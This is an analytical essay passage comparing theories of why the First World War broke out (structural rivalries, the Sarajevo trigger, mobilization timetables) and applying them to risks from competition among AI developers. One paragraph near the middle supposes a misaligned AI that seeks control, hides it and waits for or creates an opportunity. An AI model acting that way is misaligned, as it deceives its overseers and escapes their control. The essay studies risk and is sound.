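Austria-Hungary suffered most from the change. After the Balkan Wars it had no reliable partner in the region, Serbia was stronger and more hostile, and the Austro-Hungarian army was falling hopelessly behind its rivals. By older custom, all the powers would have treated the possible collapse of one of them as their concern. But for 25 days after the assassination, no government tried to organize a joint response. Schroeder thinks the powers could have asked Austria-Hungary to hand them its complaint, investigated the plot themselves and imposed any necessary penalties on Serbia. He thinks their failure even to consider this is the clearest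 sign that the old restraints had gone.

### Schroeder's use of counterfactuals

Schroeder distrusts the usual "what if?" questions. If Napoleon had died in 1799, so much would have been different that nobody could trace the consequences, whereas Schroeder thinks little would have changed if Napoleon had lost the battle of Marengo in 1800. Schroeder therefore looks for counterfactuals that historians have already assumed, often without noticing. For example, anyone who says that Germany and Austria-Hungary caused the war by gambling in July 1914 implies that they had a safer way to protect themselves.

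He then asks what the safer way could have been. Germany might have tried to loosen the alliances against it by behaving better, but its opponents would have taken this as proof that the alliances were working. Both friendly and threatening German approaches to Britain and France had failed. Austria-Hungary might have given its nationalities more rights, but that would have made it harder to agree on taxes for the army and wouldn't have changed what Serbia and Russia wanted.

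The two remedies also conflicted. Germany did restrain Austria-Hungary from 1910 to 1913, which improved German relations with Britain and Russia but left its ally weaker and more desperate.

Schroeder concludes that only a collective effort to make Austria-Hungary more secure could have kept the peace. The means existed and had often worked, but by 1914 every government thought it would be foolish to give up an advantage to do this. So governments had the means to stop the war, but it was unavoidable in the sense that none of them could seriously consider using those means. Schroeder compares them to the drivers of several trains who know which signals would prevent a crash but no longer believe that a sensible driver would give them.

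This is a strong criticism of historians who assume that the Central Powers had easy alternatives. It is less convincing as proof that the war was unavoidable, because people who don't consider an option may still be able to. Early in 1914, Russia and Germany peacefully settled a quarrel over Liman von Sanders, a German general whom the Ottomans had put in command of troops at Constantinople. Schroeder himself cites this as evidence that the old diplomacy still worked when governments tried it. On 26 July, Grey proposed a four-power conference. His proposal came late and didn't offer to take over Austria-Hungary's complaint, but it shows one foreign secretary could still imagine a joint response.

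The list of broken rules has a similar weakness. Governments also kept some rules in those years, as when they settled a crisis over Morocco at a conference in 1906. To show that restraint was declining, Schroeder would need to count the successes as well as the failures, and he doesn't. His evidence better supports the claim that war had become very probable than the claim that it was inevitable. He comes close to accepting this in the 2025 extract, where he calls a general conflict "highly likely, if not absolutely inevitable".

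Schroeder also rejects the idea that almost any trigger would have led to a general war. He argues that no great power would have started one over Alsace-Lorraine, the naval race or the colonies. Only Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary were willing to start one, and each for only one or two specific reasons. Russia, for example, would fight to stop another power from taking the straits at Constantinople or to avoid a second humiliation in the Balkans like the one in 1908–09.

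### Dry firewood

The political scientist William Thompson takes almost the opposite position. He thinks several triggers could have started the war, but he doesn't call it inevitable. He made the argument in a 2003 article, *A Streetcar Named Sarajevo*, and revised it for Goertz and Levy's collection.

Thompson studies strategic rivalries, meaning pairs of states that regard each other as competitors, enemies and possible military threats. By his count, there were 38 in 1913. Many were active, and many interlocked. Austria-Hungary's rivalry with Serbia, for instance, was tied to its rivalry with Russia, and Russia was also Germany's rival. A fight between one pair could therefore draw in other states that had no quarrel with the state that began it.

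Thompson compares such conditions to dry firewood. A woodpile needs a match to burn, but if dry piles have burned more often than wet ones, we can learn what makes fires likely without knowing who lit each match. An assassination might explain why Austria attacked Serbia, but he thinks we need to look at the rivalries around that attack to explain why it became a war involving every great power.

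His figures for rivalries among European states and other major powers show a sharp change before the war:

| Period | Rivalries | Militarized disputes | Disputes per rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1833 | 11 | 16 | 1.5 |
| 1834–1853 | 12 | 17 | 1.4 |
| 1854–1873 | 13 | 25 | 1.9 |
| 1874–1893 | 22 | 29 | 1.3 |
| 1894–1913 | 25 | 56 | 2.2 |

Thompson combines the record of disputes with three other measures: how far alliances had divided the powers into two camps, how far Britain had declined as the leading economy, and how large a share of Europe's soldiers belonged to the strongest continental power. Each runs from 0 to 1, and he averages them. The average was usually between 0.2 and 0.35 until the early 1890s. It rose to 0.46 in the late 1890s and reached 0.67 in 1910–13.

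These numbers make the argument much easier to examine than Schroeder's. For example, the average was at its lowest, 0.20, in the period that began with the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. So the average is a poor guide to whether two great powers will fight, though it may be better at predicting whether their war will spread, since the Franco-Prussian War didn't.

The measure of disputes accounted for about 70% of the final rise, from 0.47 to 0.67, and some of those disputes were part of the Balkan Wars. Earlier fighting may well make later fighting more likely, but an index that includes it is a weaker measure of the underlying pressures than its name, "structural change", suggests.

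Thompson's data also show governments easing their rivalries. Ten rivalries had three or more disputes in the two decades before the war. Britain deliberately wound down its rivalries with France and the United States, and Russia and Japan did the same with theirs. They did so partly to concentrate on other rivals, including Germany, so easing one rivalry could make another more dangerous. Still, governments that could settle their differences in order to concentrate on other rivals might also have settled them for a better reason.

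### Waiting for a streetcar

The streetcar in Thompson's title goes back to McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser. In February 1965, Vietnamese communist fighters attacked an American base at Pleiku while Bundy was visiting South Vietnam, and the United States responded by bombing the North. The journalist David Halberstam later reported Bundy's remark that "Pleikus are streetcars", meaning that if you are waiting for one, it will come along.

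Thompson applies the same reasoning to the War of Jenkins' Ear, which Britain began against Spain in 1739 after a captain named Jenkins brought his severed ear to Parliament and blamed the Spanish coast guard. But some British politicians already wanted to gain ground in the Caribbean, and Thompson finds it easy to imagine another grievance leading to war just as easily.

In both examples, somebody was already waiting for a trigger. This makes the streetcar argument much stronger, because people who want a war can use a trigger that others would ignore. If nobody is waiting, a crisis may pass without war. Europe had serious crises in 1905, 1908, 1911 and 1912–13, and none led to a general war. Schroeder notes that Germany and Austria-Hungary passed up several chances to fight in these years, when their prospects were better than in 1914.

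If each of those four crises had had a 50% chance of starting a general war, Europe would have had only about a 6% chance of getting through them all without one. At 20% each, the chance would have been about 41%. That Europe did get through them is evidence for the lower figure, though four crises are too few to settle the question.

Hinsley could still be right if the figure were lower. With a crisis every two years or so and a 20% risk each time, the chance of a general war in the eight years after a peaceful 1914 would have been about 59%. This assumes that the risk stayed the same, but Lebow expects that it would have fallen after a few more years of peace. If it had halved to 10%, the chance over those eight years would have been about 34%, and Hinsley would more likely have been wrong than right.

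Thompson is more cautious than Hinsley on this point. He writes that without Sarajevo, something else "might have (not would have)" led to the same outcome.

### How much one war can show

More broadly, Thompson complains that scholars spend too long on a single war. He would rather ask when wars involving all the major powers become more or less likely, and he thinks a large set of cases could also show how much triggers matter. Triggers would not be necessary if war usually followed from certain conditions even when nobody could find a notable trigger. If a suitable trigger nearly always turned up when the conditions were present, scholars could safely take triggers for granted.

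Such a test needs cases both with and without war. Someone who examined only burned woodpiles might notice that all of them had been dry, but wouldn't know how many dry ones never caught fire. Thompson asks for cases without war, and he admits that one war isn't enough to decide between his view and Lebow's.

His own statistics don't fully meet this standard. They cover almost a century, but that period led to only one war of the kind he wants to explain, which began just after the series ends. He adds that since 1494 the lead in the world economy has never passed from one state to another without a long period of intense fighting. That gives five cases, counting the two world wars as one. There are no peaceful changes to compare them with, so it is hard to tell whether the change of leader caused the fighting or whether Europe's powers would have fought as much anyway.

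Another objection is that structural measures hardly changed between 1912 and 1914. The alliances and most of the rivalries were the same, and Britain's relative decline was gradual. Yet the powers avoided a great war in the Balkan crisis of winter 1912–13 but not in the one of July 1914. Conditions that stayed the same can't explain why the outcomes differed, as Jack Levy and William Mulligan argue against the streetcar view. Thompson's average doesn't resolve this, because it has a single value for 1910–13.

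Thompson could reply that he never set out to explain the date, just as a forester can say that a dry forest will probably burn this summer without naming the day. That reply is fair if the forecast has a time limit, as the forester's does. A forecast of war "sooner or later" is nearly impossible to refute, because every peaceful year can count as a postponement.

The objection also works better against some structural pressures than others. In the Goertz and Levy collection, Levy argues that one of these pressures was growing quickly. Russia was enlarging its army and improving its railways, and German generals feared that within a few years they could no longer win a two-front war. Levy thinks their wish to fight before then was probably the most important reason a general war came in 1914 and not in an earlier crisis. Austria-Hungary's position, which Schroeder emphasizes, also became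 much worse during 1913. Measures of Russian railway building or of Austria-Hungary's remaining partners might therefore explain the timing better than a count of alliances.

### Measuring the pressure on AI developers

The same tests apply to the argument that competition makes AI developers careless. Its defenders could measure competitive pressure by how many months separate the leading companies and how much money depends on being first. They could measure carelessness by how long each company tests a model before release and how often managers overrule safety staff.

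They would then need comparison cases in which the pressure was weak or absent. If a company with a year's lead tests its models no longer than one with a rival two weeks behind, competition probably isn't shortening the tests. The managers may believe their models are safe, in which case an agreement to slow down together would do less good than better evidence of danger. They couldn't distinguish these explanations by studying only companies in a close race. They should also include decisions that don't fit the competition explanation, such as the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

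Researchers can also count accidents and near misses, much as Thompson counted disputes, but they can't yet measure how often an accident becomes a catastrophe. For evidence about that, they can draw comparisons with other dangerous rivalries.

The Cold War is also relevant to any comparison between AI and 1914. The United States and the Soviet Union were intense rivals for more than forty years, with crises over Berlin and Cuba, but never fought a general war. Fear of nuclear weapons may explain the difference, because leaders on both sides knew that a war could destroy their own country. A similar fear would restrain AI developers only if they believed that carelessness could destroy them too, and researchers could find out how many believe this.

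## Triggers: the case that war in 1914 depended on the assassination

In his chapter of the collection by Goertz and Levy, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow criticizes the belief that some crisis was bound to start a great war. He contrasts Europe with a lump of uranium-235. Physicists can take the trigger for granted when the lump is above a certain size, because some of its trillions of atoms will soon release the neutrons that start a chain reaction. Europe had only a few great powers, and Lebow thinks a suitable trigger might never have come while they were ready to fight.

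Lebow agrees with Thompson and Schroeder that Europe was prone to war by 1914. But he argues that this condition was recent, that it would probably have lasted only two or three more years, and that very few events could have turned it into a general war.

### Three chains of causes

Lebow traces the war to three largely separate chains of causes. One began with Germany's position between France and Russia. Germany's plan to defeat France first would work only if the Russian army advanced slowly, and Russia was building railways that would soon let its army move faster. France had helped to pay for them, hoping to make Germany more cautious. Instead, the railways led German leaders to conclude that if war was coming, they should fight it soon.

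The chain of events that led Austria-Hungary to war ran through the Balkans, where Serbia had doubled its territory and population in the wars of 1912–13. With Russian support, Serbia then tried to organize a Balkan alliance against Austria-Hungary and encouraged unrest among the empire's Slavs.

The revolution of 1905 and defeat by Japan had weakened Russia's government, and in 1909 it had to accept Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia. Russian leaders decided that they must not back down again.

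Each chain led to what Lebow calls a gestalt shift, a sudden change in how leaders saw their situation and what they would risk. Russia's shift came in 1909, and Austria-Hungary's and Germany's came in 1913–14. None of these governments understood how far the others had changed. German leaders, for instance, expected Russia to back down over Serbia as it had in 1909. Lebow argues that war required all three shifts. If the Austro-Hungarian and German shifts had been even two years apart, he thinks, Austria-Hungary would have been less determined to destroy Serbia, or Germany less willing to encourage it.

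The chains were less separate than this suggests. Germany and Austria-Hungary both feared Russia, and German generals were worried partly because their Austrian ally was getting weaker. Lebow also says that the assassination itself set off the shifts in Vienna and Berlin. If so, the shifts happened together because they had the same cause, and the coincidence was that both governments already felt insecure when the archduke died. The timing is then less remarkable than Lebow claims, but his case depends even more on the assassination.

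### More than a pretext

Some triggers only give leaders an excuse for a war they already want. Lebow's examples are Hitler in 1939 and Lyndon Johnson in 1964, who both invented pretexts when their opponents did not provide them. Other triggers change what leaders want, and Lebow considers Sarajevo the clearest case. In June 1914, Austria-Hungary's foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, was starting a diplomatic campaign to improve the empire's position in the Balkans without war. A few weeks later, after the assassination, he wanted to attack Serbia.

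Lebow lists six effects of the assassination and thinks that all of them were probably necessary for war:

- Austrian leaders believed that a weak response would encourage the empire's enemies at home and abroad.
- The murder shocked Wilhelm and the Austrian emperor, Franz Joseph, and made both more willing to act.
- It removed the leading opponent of war in Vienna.
- It may have persuaded Bethmann Hollweg to accept a risk of war that he had previously refused.
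- It helped him win the support of Germany's Social Democrats, without which he would not have risked war.
- It allowed Wilhelm and Bethmann Hollweg to move toward war in small steps and to believe that others were responsible.

The third effect, the removal of an opponent of war, is unusual for a trigger. Franz Ferdinand expected a war between Austria-Hungary and Russia to end with the overthrow of one dynasty or both. He doubted that the army was ready, and a war would have made it impossible to reorganize the empire as he wanted to do once he became emperor. Williamson (1974) argues in *Influence, Power, and the Policy Process* that Franz Ferdinand's death suddenly changed how the monarchy made decisions. His death also wrongly convinced leaders in Vienna that solidarity between monarchs would keep Russia from defending Serbia.

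Williamson later separated the archduke's influence from the shock of the attack by imagining a different victim. General Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, was riding in the archduke's car and belonged to the war party. If Princip had killed Potiorek instead, Vienna would still have had a grievance against Serbia, but Franz Ferdinand would have been alive to argue for restraint alongside István Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, who opposed war in early July. The two men were normally at odds, so their agreement would have carried weight. Lebow thinks Berchtold and Franz Joseph would probably have chosen diplomacy.

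The evidence for the other effects is uneven. Sympathy for Austria-Hungary helped win over the Social Democrats, but so did their fear of Russia, and another crisis in which Russia mobilized before Germany might have persuaded them too.

The list also makes it easy to commit the multiple-stage fallacy. If some other crisis had a 50% chance of meeting each of the six requirements, and the requirements were independent, it would have had less than a 2% chance of meeting them all. But they weren't independent, because an event that badly frightened Austrian leaders would probably also have made German leaders more willing to help. Lebow gives good reasons to think that Sarajevo was an unusually dangerous trigger, but we can't work out from the list how unusual it was.

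### The failed bomb and the wrong turn

Lebow uses what he calls minimal-rewrite counterfactuals to test whether the assassination was contingent. Each makes a small change to the past that could really have happened, given the technology, culture and timing. He considers an outcome more contingent if it takes fewer such changes to prevent it, if many different changes would prevent it, and if they come shortly before it.

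Historians need a rule like this because they can imagine unlimited alternative pasts. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, warns against "counterfactuals of convenience", which people construct to support an interpretation they already prefer. In an article for the American Historical Association (2015), Yoav Tenembaum argues that a meteorite hitting Princip before he can shoot belongs to science fiction, but that Princip could easily have failed.

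Counterfactuals can also rest on good evidence. *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (Lebow 2000) gives the example of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer arrested as a Soviet spy. After his arrest, the CIA had a team of experts imagine security procedures that the agency might have had and ask which would have caught him sooner. The team knew enough about his habits and his Soviet contacts to answer with some precision.

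The evidence about Sarajevo is also detailed. On the morning of 28 June, six armed conspirators were waiting along the archduke's route. One threw a bomb at his open car. The driver saw it and accelerated. The bomb bounced off the folded roof and exploded under the car behind, injuring two officers.

After a ceremony at the city hall, Franz Ferdinand insisted on visiting one of the injured men in the hospital. For safety, Potiorek advised a different route, straight along the river. But the lead car mistakenly turned into a street on the original route, and the archduke's driver began to follow. Potiorek ordered him to stop and back up. Princip happened to be standing at that corner and fired twice from close range.

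If the drivers had stayed by the river instead of making the wrong turn, they would have passed Princip at high speed. Franz Ferdinand could also have left Sarajevo straight after the ceremony, as some of his party urged, or canceled the visit the evening before, when his chamberlain advised it. Each of these changes is plausible, so Lebow concludes that the assassination was highly contingent.

Small changes could also have made the archduke's death more likely. If the driver had reacted more slowly to the bomb, Franz Ferdinand might have died before he reached the city hall, and Princip would not have needed the wrong turn. With six armed conspirators and poor security, the visit was dangerous from the start. Lebow's rewrites show that Franz Ferdinand could easily have survived, but to estimate how likely he was to survive, we would also have to consider changes like a slower driver.

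The war may not have been contingent even if the assassination was. In *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, Lebow (2009) describes how he and Richard Herrmann interviewed politicians, diplomats and officers who had helped to end the Cold War. Almost all of them believed that it had to end when and how it did, yet they also insisted that crucial steps, such as the unification of Germany, could easily have failed without their own skill.

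Lebow sees a contradiction here, and he is right about how the war came about. But an outcome can be almost certain even when each route to it could easily have been blocked, just as the flask of boiling water would have cracked even if a different molecule had struck it. To show that the war was contingent, Lebow also has to show that Europe was unlikely to reach it by another route.

### How long the danger would have lasted

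He begins by asking who else might have started a great war. Britain was content with things as they were and preoccupied with Ireland. France wanted Alsace-Lorraine back but had been on the defensive since 1871. Serbia was busy governing its new subjects in Macedonia, and Russian leaders did not want a war. In 1910, the German foreign minister, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, remarked that if Germany did not bring about a war, nobody else would.

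Lebow thinks the danger would have passed by 1916 or 1917. The German general staff calculated that by then Germany could no longer hope to defeat France and Russia one after the other. The army could not get money for many more troops, and nobody had yet developed the fast tank warfare of 1940. The generals would therefore have had to plan for defense, which would have given them much less reason to strike first.

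If Franz Ferdinand had lived, he would have become emperor when Franz Joseph died in 1916. He planned to weaken the Hungarian leadership by extending the vote to Hungary's minorities. Lebow thinks the resulting conflict could have brought the empire close to civil war and left it unable to attack Serbia. Russia might also have had another revolution.

In the same collection, Levy accepts most of this analysis but doubts that Europe would have reached 1917 in peace. He argues that German generals would have agreed with Lebow about 1917, and so would have pressed Germany's political leaders to find another opportunity for war before then. An approaching deadline may make war less likely after it passes but more likely just before it. Princip reportedly said in prison that Germany would have found another excuse, although he had an obvious motive for believing this.

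Lebow's best evidence against Levy is that German chancellors had rejected the army's demands for war in 1905 and 1912. In his account, Wilhelm and Bethmann Hollweg could not bring themselves to start a great war openly. In July 1914 they did not have to make that decision, because Vienna asked only for their support if Russia intervened. The historian Christopher Clark told NPR in *World without WWI featuring Lenin lyricist and health nut Hitler* (2014) that no European great power was planning a war of aggression against a neighbor. But the earlier refusals are weaker evidence of what Germany would have done in 1915 or 1916, when the generals could have said that this was their last chance.

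Lebow has stated his conclusion in stronger and weaker forms. In the 2005 chapter, he writes that Germany might have reached 1917 at peace. *What if World War I had never happened*, the Forward's review of his 2014 book *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!*, reports his view that leaders would probably have become less willing to risk war within several years. It also describes the book's premise, that the war would never have happened if the archduke had escaped. His evidence supports the first claim and perhaps the second, but it does not show that the war would never have happened.

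### Why earlier crises ended peacefully

In *First World War*, Mulligan asks why a general war didn't break out much earlier if Europe was so militarized. He and Levy took up this question in *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (2021), which compares the July crisis with the Balkan crises of 1912–13. They chose these crises for their similarity. In each, Austria-Hungary wanted to limit Serbia or its ally Montenegro, and Russia backed the smaller state. The alliances and most of the leaders were also the same.

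Conditions that stayed the same may have been necessary for war, but they cannot explain why only the later crisis led to it. Levy and Mulligan identify three changes. Power in the Balkans had shifted against Austria-Hungary. Governments' confidence in their allies had changed. German leaders, for example, worried that Austria-Hungary would decline even faster without their support. Germany also supported its ally much more firmly. In February 1913, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, had discouraged his Austrian counterpart, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, from attacking Serbia. Moltke thought the German public would not support a war that Austria-Hungary seemed to have provoked. In July 1914, Germany gave Vienna the blank check.

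Thompson could accept all three changes as part of a structural explanation. But Levy and Mulligan's explanation also depends on the death of Franz Ferdinand, which removed Vienna's strongest advocate of peace just when the other changes had made war more attractive. Levy's view is therefore closer to Lebow's than it was in 2005.

The archduke had not always advocated peace. In December 1912, after Serbian troops reached the Adriatic, he briefly supported military action. Berchtold and Franz Joseph refused, and the peace held. By early 1913, Franz Ferdinand was again opposing Conrad's calls for war.

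So Vienna could keep the peace without Franz Ferdinand's help as long as the emperor and the foreign minister wanted it. By July 1914 they no longer did, and an opponent of war as senior as he was might have mattered a great deal. But he had changed his mind once and could have done so again. If he had survived the shooting and his wife had not, we can't assume he would have argued for restraint. The 1912 episode is stronger evidence against the claim that he would have prevented war in any later crisis than against the claim that his absence mattered in July 1914.

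Levy and Mulligan also answer the argument that another crisis would have led to war anyway. The last such crisis came in October 1913, when Serbian troops had moved into Albania and Austria-Hungary gave them eight days to leave. Wilhelm supported the ultimatum, Russia advised Serbia to give way, and the troops left. Vienna accepted this peaceful settlement even though it had a grievance and German support. A structural explanation therefore needs to show that another crisis would have come and that leaders would have used it to start a war.

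### Seven crises and one war

Thompson could answer that one missed streetcar proves little if streetcars come often. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how often they would have to come.

Between 1905 and 1914, Europe had about seven crises that might have led to a general war. There were two over Morocco, in 1905–06 and 1911, and one over Bosnia in 1908–09. Three more arose from the Balkan Wars, in the winter of 1912–13, the following spring and October 1913. The seventh was the July crisis, and it was the only one that led to war. Suppose, then, that every such crisis had a one in seven chance of doing so. If the summer of 1914 had been peaceful, the chance of a later war would have been

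P(war) = 1 − (6/7)ⁿ

Here n is the number of further crises before the pressure for war fades. If crises had continued at the old rate of seven in a little over nine years, about two more would have occurred during Lebow's dangerous period, giving a 27% chance of war. If the pressure had lasted another nine years, there would have been seven more crises and a 66% chance of war. Hinsley's confidence that another crisis would have brought war "at no distant date" is therefore justified only if the danger would have lasted a long time or each crisis carried a much higher risk.

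Each side could also dispute the one in seven:

| After a peaceful summer in 1914 | Chance of a great war |
|---|---|
| Seven more crises, each with a one in seven chance | 66% |
| Two more crises, each with a one in seven chance | 27% |
| Two more crises, each with a 4% chance | 8% |
| Two more crises, the first with a one in three chance and the second with one in two | 67% |

The third row shows the result if some triggers are more dangerous than others, as Lebow maintains. If only one crisis in fifty is like Sarajevo and certain to bring war, and each of the others has a 2% chance, the average is about 4% per crisis. On this view, the one-in-seven rate is too high because the short record happens to include a very rare event.

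The last row fits Levy's 2005 argument. As the deadline approached, German leaders would have become more willing to use a crisis, or even to create one, so each crisis would have carried a higher risk of war. Two crises could then be as dangerous as seven ordinary ones. Lebow and Levy can agree that the opportunity for war would have closed by 1917 and still disagree about whether war would have broken out before then.

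The record can't settle this dispute. Six peaceful crises followed by a war best fit a one in seven chance of war in each crisis, but that record would still be nearly half as likely if the chance were 3%, and a third as likely if it were 40%. Over two more crises, a 3% chance in each would give a 6% chance of war, while a 40% chance in each would give 64%. Historians have to learn more from how each crisis developed, as Levy and Mulligan do, than from counting crises.

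The crises also affected one another. Russia's retreat in 1909 kept the peace that year, but it made Russian leaders more determined to stand firm in 1914. A settlement can reduce the risk of war in the next crisis if it satisfies both sides, or increase it if one side feels humiliated.

### What an unnamed trigger leaves to explain

People who argue for AI catastrophe can leave the trigger unnamed, as Hinsley did. But they should give some account of how often triggers occur, how likely each is to escalate, and how long the underlying pressure will last. Chin's flowchart for geopolitical conflict, in which war could follow from any event, includes none of these.

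The last estimate, of how long the pressure to hurry will last, can matter as much as the other two. Suppose, for illustration, that AI companies have four serious accidents a year and that each has a 1% chance of growing into a catastrophe. The total risk is about 11% if the pressure lasts three years and 55% if it lasts twenty. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI companies are today could reach these different figures if one expects an effective treaty soon and the other expects the race to go on.

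Researchers can count AI accidents, but estimating how likely one is to escalate is much harder because none has yet caused a catastrophe. If each accident had a 5% chance of causing one, a run of thirty without a catastrophe would still happen about one time in five. The accidents also differ, as the crises before 1914 did. A customer service program that insults people is little help in predicting what could happen when a research model gains access to the internet. It would be more useful to study what kept each of the most serious accidents from escalating and whether the same safeguard would work again.

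The chance of escalation may also change. More capable systems could make each accident more dangerous, much as Levy thinks the approaching deadline would have made each crisis more dangerous. But an accident can also make companies more careful, as one did when OpenAI paused training in September 2026.

These estimates matter most for the argument from competition, because companies that cut corners don't want a catastrophe, so one would have to result from accidents. In the misalignment argument, an AI that wanted control and could hide this would resemble a leader looking for an excuse for war, since it could wait for a good opportunity or create one. How often accidents happen would then matter much less than whether such an AI exists and how long it could go undetected.

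## Mobilization: automatic escalation or deliberate choice

Even a dangerous trigger leads to a general war only if the conflict spreads. Many accounts of 1914 attribute the spread to mobilization. In these accounts, once Russia called up its army, the other armies' timetables made a general war unavoidable, whatever the leaders wanted.

The continental powers relied on reservists to multiply their armies within about two weeks. The men, horses and guns traveled by rail, so staff officers planned the train schedules long in advance, and changing one part could delay the rest. In August 1914, a German troop train crossed the Hohenzollern bridge in Cologne about every ten minutes for more than two weeks.

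Most countries could mobilize and then wait, but Germany's plan hardly allowed it to wait. Alfred von Schlieffen, who led the German general staff until 1906, expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. He expected Russia to mobilize slowly, so he planned for most of the German army to attack France, win in about six weeks, and then turn east. Each day of Russian preparation that Germany didn't match made the plan harder to carry out.

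The German army planned to reach France through Belgium, and it needed the railway lines through Liège, a city ringed by forts. Moltke, Schlieffen's successor, wanted to capture the city's bridges and tunnels intact. He thought this required a surprise attack, before the Belgians fortified the ground between the forts. German mobilization therefore included an attack on neutral Belgium within days.

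### The pull of the timetables

Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962) and A. J. P. Taylor's *War by Timetable* (1969) made the timetable argument famous. Tuchman wrote that heads of state tried to back away at the last moment but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". Taylor thought Germany's mobilization was the decisive step and blamed the plan Schlieffen had left behind for turning a Balkan conflict into a European one.

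Tuchman's own book describes an episode that counts against this view. On 1 August, a mistaken report from London suggested that Britain would stay neutral if Germany left France alone. Wilhelm wanted to send the whole army against Russia. Moltke objected that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men, but Wilhelm overruled him, and Berlin accepted the offer before learning of the mistake. After the war, the general in charge of the railways published charts to show that he could have moved four of the seven armies to the east by 15 August. If he was right, the timetables were less rigid than Moltke claimed, even after mobilization had begun.

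Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, attributes the haste to what people believed about war. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large advantage, but European officers thought attackers had it. The French general Ferdinand Foch tried to prove that faster-firing rifles helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everybody fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. With rifles that fire ten times as fast, the difference grows to 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and Foch ignored the fact that men in a trench are much harder to hit than men running toward it.

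If attack is that strong, a short delay can lose a war. Joseph Joffre, the head of the French army, told his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Moltke warned Austria-Hungary that "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". Leaders also thought an enemy might secretly get a head start. Van Evera counts five steps that leaders may have taken during the crisis to move first. He finds that governments tried to hide four of them, including Russia's general mobilization and the German attack on Liège.

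The advantage of moving first was small. Van Evera estimates that governments usually detected an opponent's secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two, so the first mover gained at most two to four days. Not every general thought those days mattered. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, said at one point that Germany could afford to mobilize two or three days after Russia, because it would still finish sooner. Van Evera concludes only that the desire to move first contributed to the war "in some modest measure".

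This argument is better than Tuchman's because it explains why people who were free to wait decided not to. Its weakness is that speed did matter to Germany. A well-prepared defense might have stopped German troops at Liège, but they took it in time to march into France. Van Evera can reply that Germany needed speed only because its generals had chosen a plan based on the assumption that attack would succeed.

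### Trachtenberg's objection

The historian Marc Trachtenberg objected in 1990 that a system everybody understands can't drag anybody into war. Goertz and Levy quote the argument at length. Its steps are:

1. Everyone in power knew that a Russian or German general mobilization would lead to war.
2. Political leaders were free to refuse it, because neither military necessity nor pressure from the generals forced their hands.
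3. So a leader who ordered general mobilization was choosing war with open eyes.
4. The cause of the war was therefore that choice, and the mobilization system caused it no more than any other opening move in a war does.

The first two steps are claims about what happened in July 1914, and the evidence is better for the second.

Russian leaders knew by 30 July that general mobilization would probably mean war with Germany. The tsar had already canceled it once. But they seem to have misunderstood the earlier steps. In his chapter of the Goertz and Levy collection, Levy argues that Sergei Sazonov, the foreign minister, saw a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary as a way to apply pressure without war. He didn't realize that Austria-Hungary would respond with a general mobilization, which would bring in Germany. The Russian chief of the general staff had held the post for only five months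 and didn't warn him. On 27 July, the German foreign secretary had also told the British and French ambassadors that Germany would not mobilize if Russia mobilized only in the south.

A partial mobilization would also have disrupted the railways so badly that Russia couldn't have carried out a general one for months. When the generals explained this, Sazonov came to support general mobilization. According to Van Evera, Sazonov may have hoped to keep even that secret. The next morning, the German ambassador astonished officials at the foreign ministry by arriving with one of the red posters calling up reservists.

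Some evidence points the other way. On 24 and 25 July, Russia decided on secret preparations that would let it mobilize faster later. Trachtenberg infers from the secrecy that the Russians knew these measures were dangerous (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017, *New Light on 1914?*). The head of the army's mobilization section later wrote that after 24 July "the war was already a decided thing", and that the telegrams that followed were just for show. Trachtenberg finds this too extreme, and an officer who had worked on mobilization might well have exaggerated its importance.

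The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, refused to order mobilization on 29 July. The next day he rejected the army's demand for a proclamation of imminent danger of war, and he agreed to mobilize only after news of Russia's general mobilization arrived on 31 July. This is strong evidence that he was free to refuse. But he apparently didn't learn until 31 July that the plan included an immediate attack on Liège. If so, he spent most of the crisis without knowing how little time mobilization would leave for diplomacy.

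In the early hours of 30 July, Bethmann also tried to make Austria-Hungary accept a compromise under which its troops would occupy Belgrade and stop there. Trachtenberg thinks the news of Russia's partial mobilization frightened him into this. Levy thinks the cause was a warning from Grey that Britain would probably fight. He points out that Bethmann had just described the Russian measure as "far from meaning war" and changed his tone only after he heard from London. On either account, Bethmann saw a general war coming and tried to avoid it.

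### What the objection leaves standing

Levy agrees that leaders had choices, but he thinks some of them misjudged how much time they had. Austria-Hungary couldn't invade Serbia before 12 August. It had about 30 divisions for the Russian front, 10 for Serbia, and 12 that could go to either but couldn't easily change direction once they had left. The longer Russia waited, the more of those 12 would have been stuck in the south, so Russia would have been safer if it had delayed for several days. Sazonov and the generals didn't see this and gave up time that Bethmann might have used to press Vienna.

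Trachtenberg also moves too quickly in his fourth step. A leader can understand a mobilization system perfectly and still face a worse choice because of it. If Germany had planned to mobilize and wait behind its borders, as Russia could, the tsar's mobilization order might have led to weeks of tense negotiation with both sides mobilized. If those negotiations had failed, somebody would still have had to decide to start a war in September. Germany's actual plan removed the need for that further decision, so it helped to cause the war even if everyone understood it. Trachtenberg could answer that leaders who were willing to accept war on 31 July would also have accepted it in September. That may be true of some, but Bethmann's behavior on 30 July makes it doubtful that it was true of all.

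By 2017 Trachtenberg had accepted a good part of the older view. He largely agrees that Russia's general mobilization cut short negotiations that would normally have produced an agreement. But he points out that those negotiations had begun only because armies were moving. Until 29 July, German officials had assumed that Russia was bluffing. The most convincing way for a state to show that it wasn't bluffing was to prepare for war, which was also the most likely way to start one. So it isn't clear that slower mobilization would have brought peace, since it might also have reduced the pressure to compromise.

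### The winter of 1912–13

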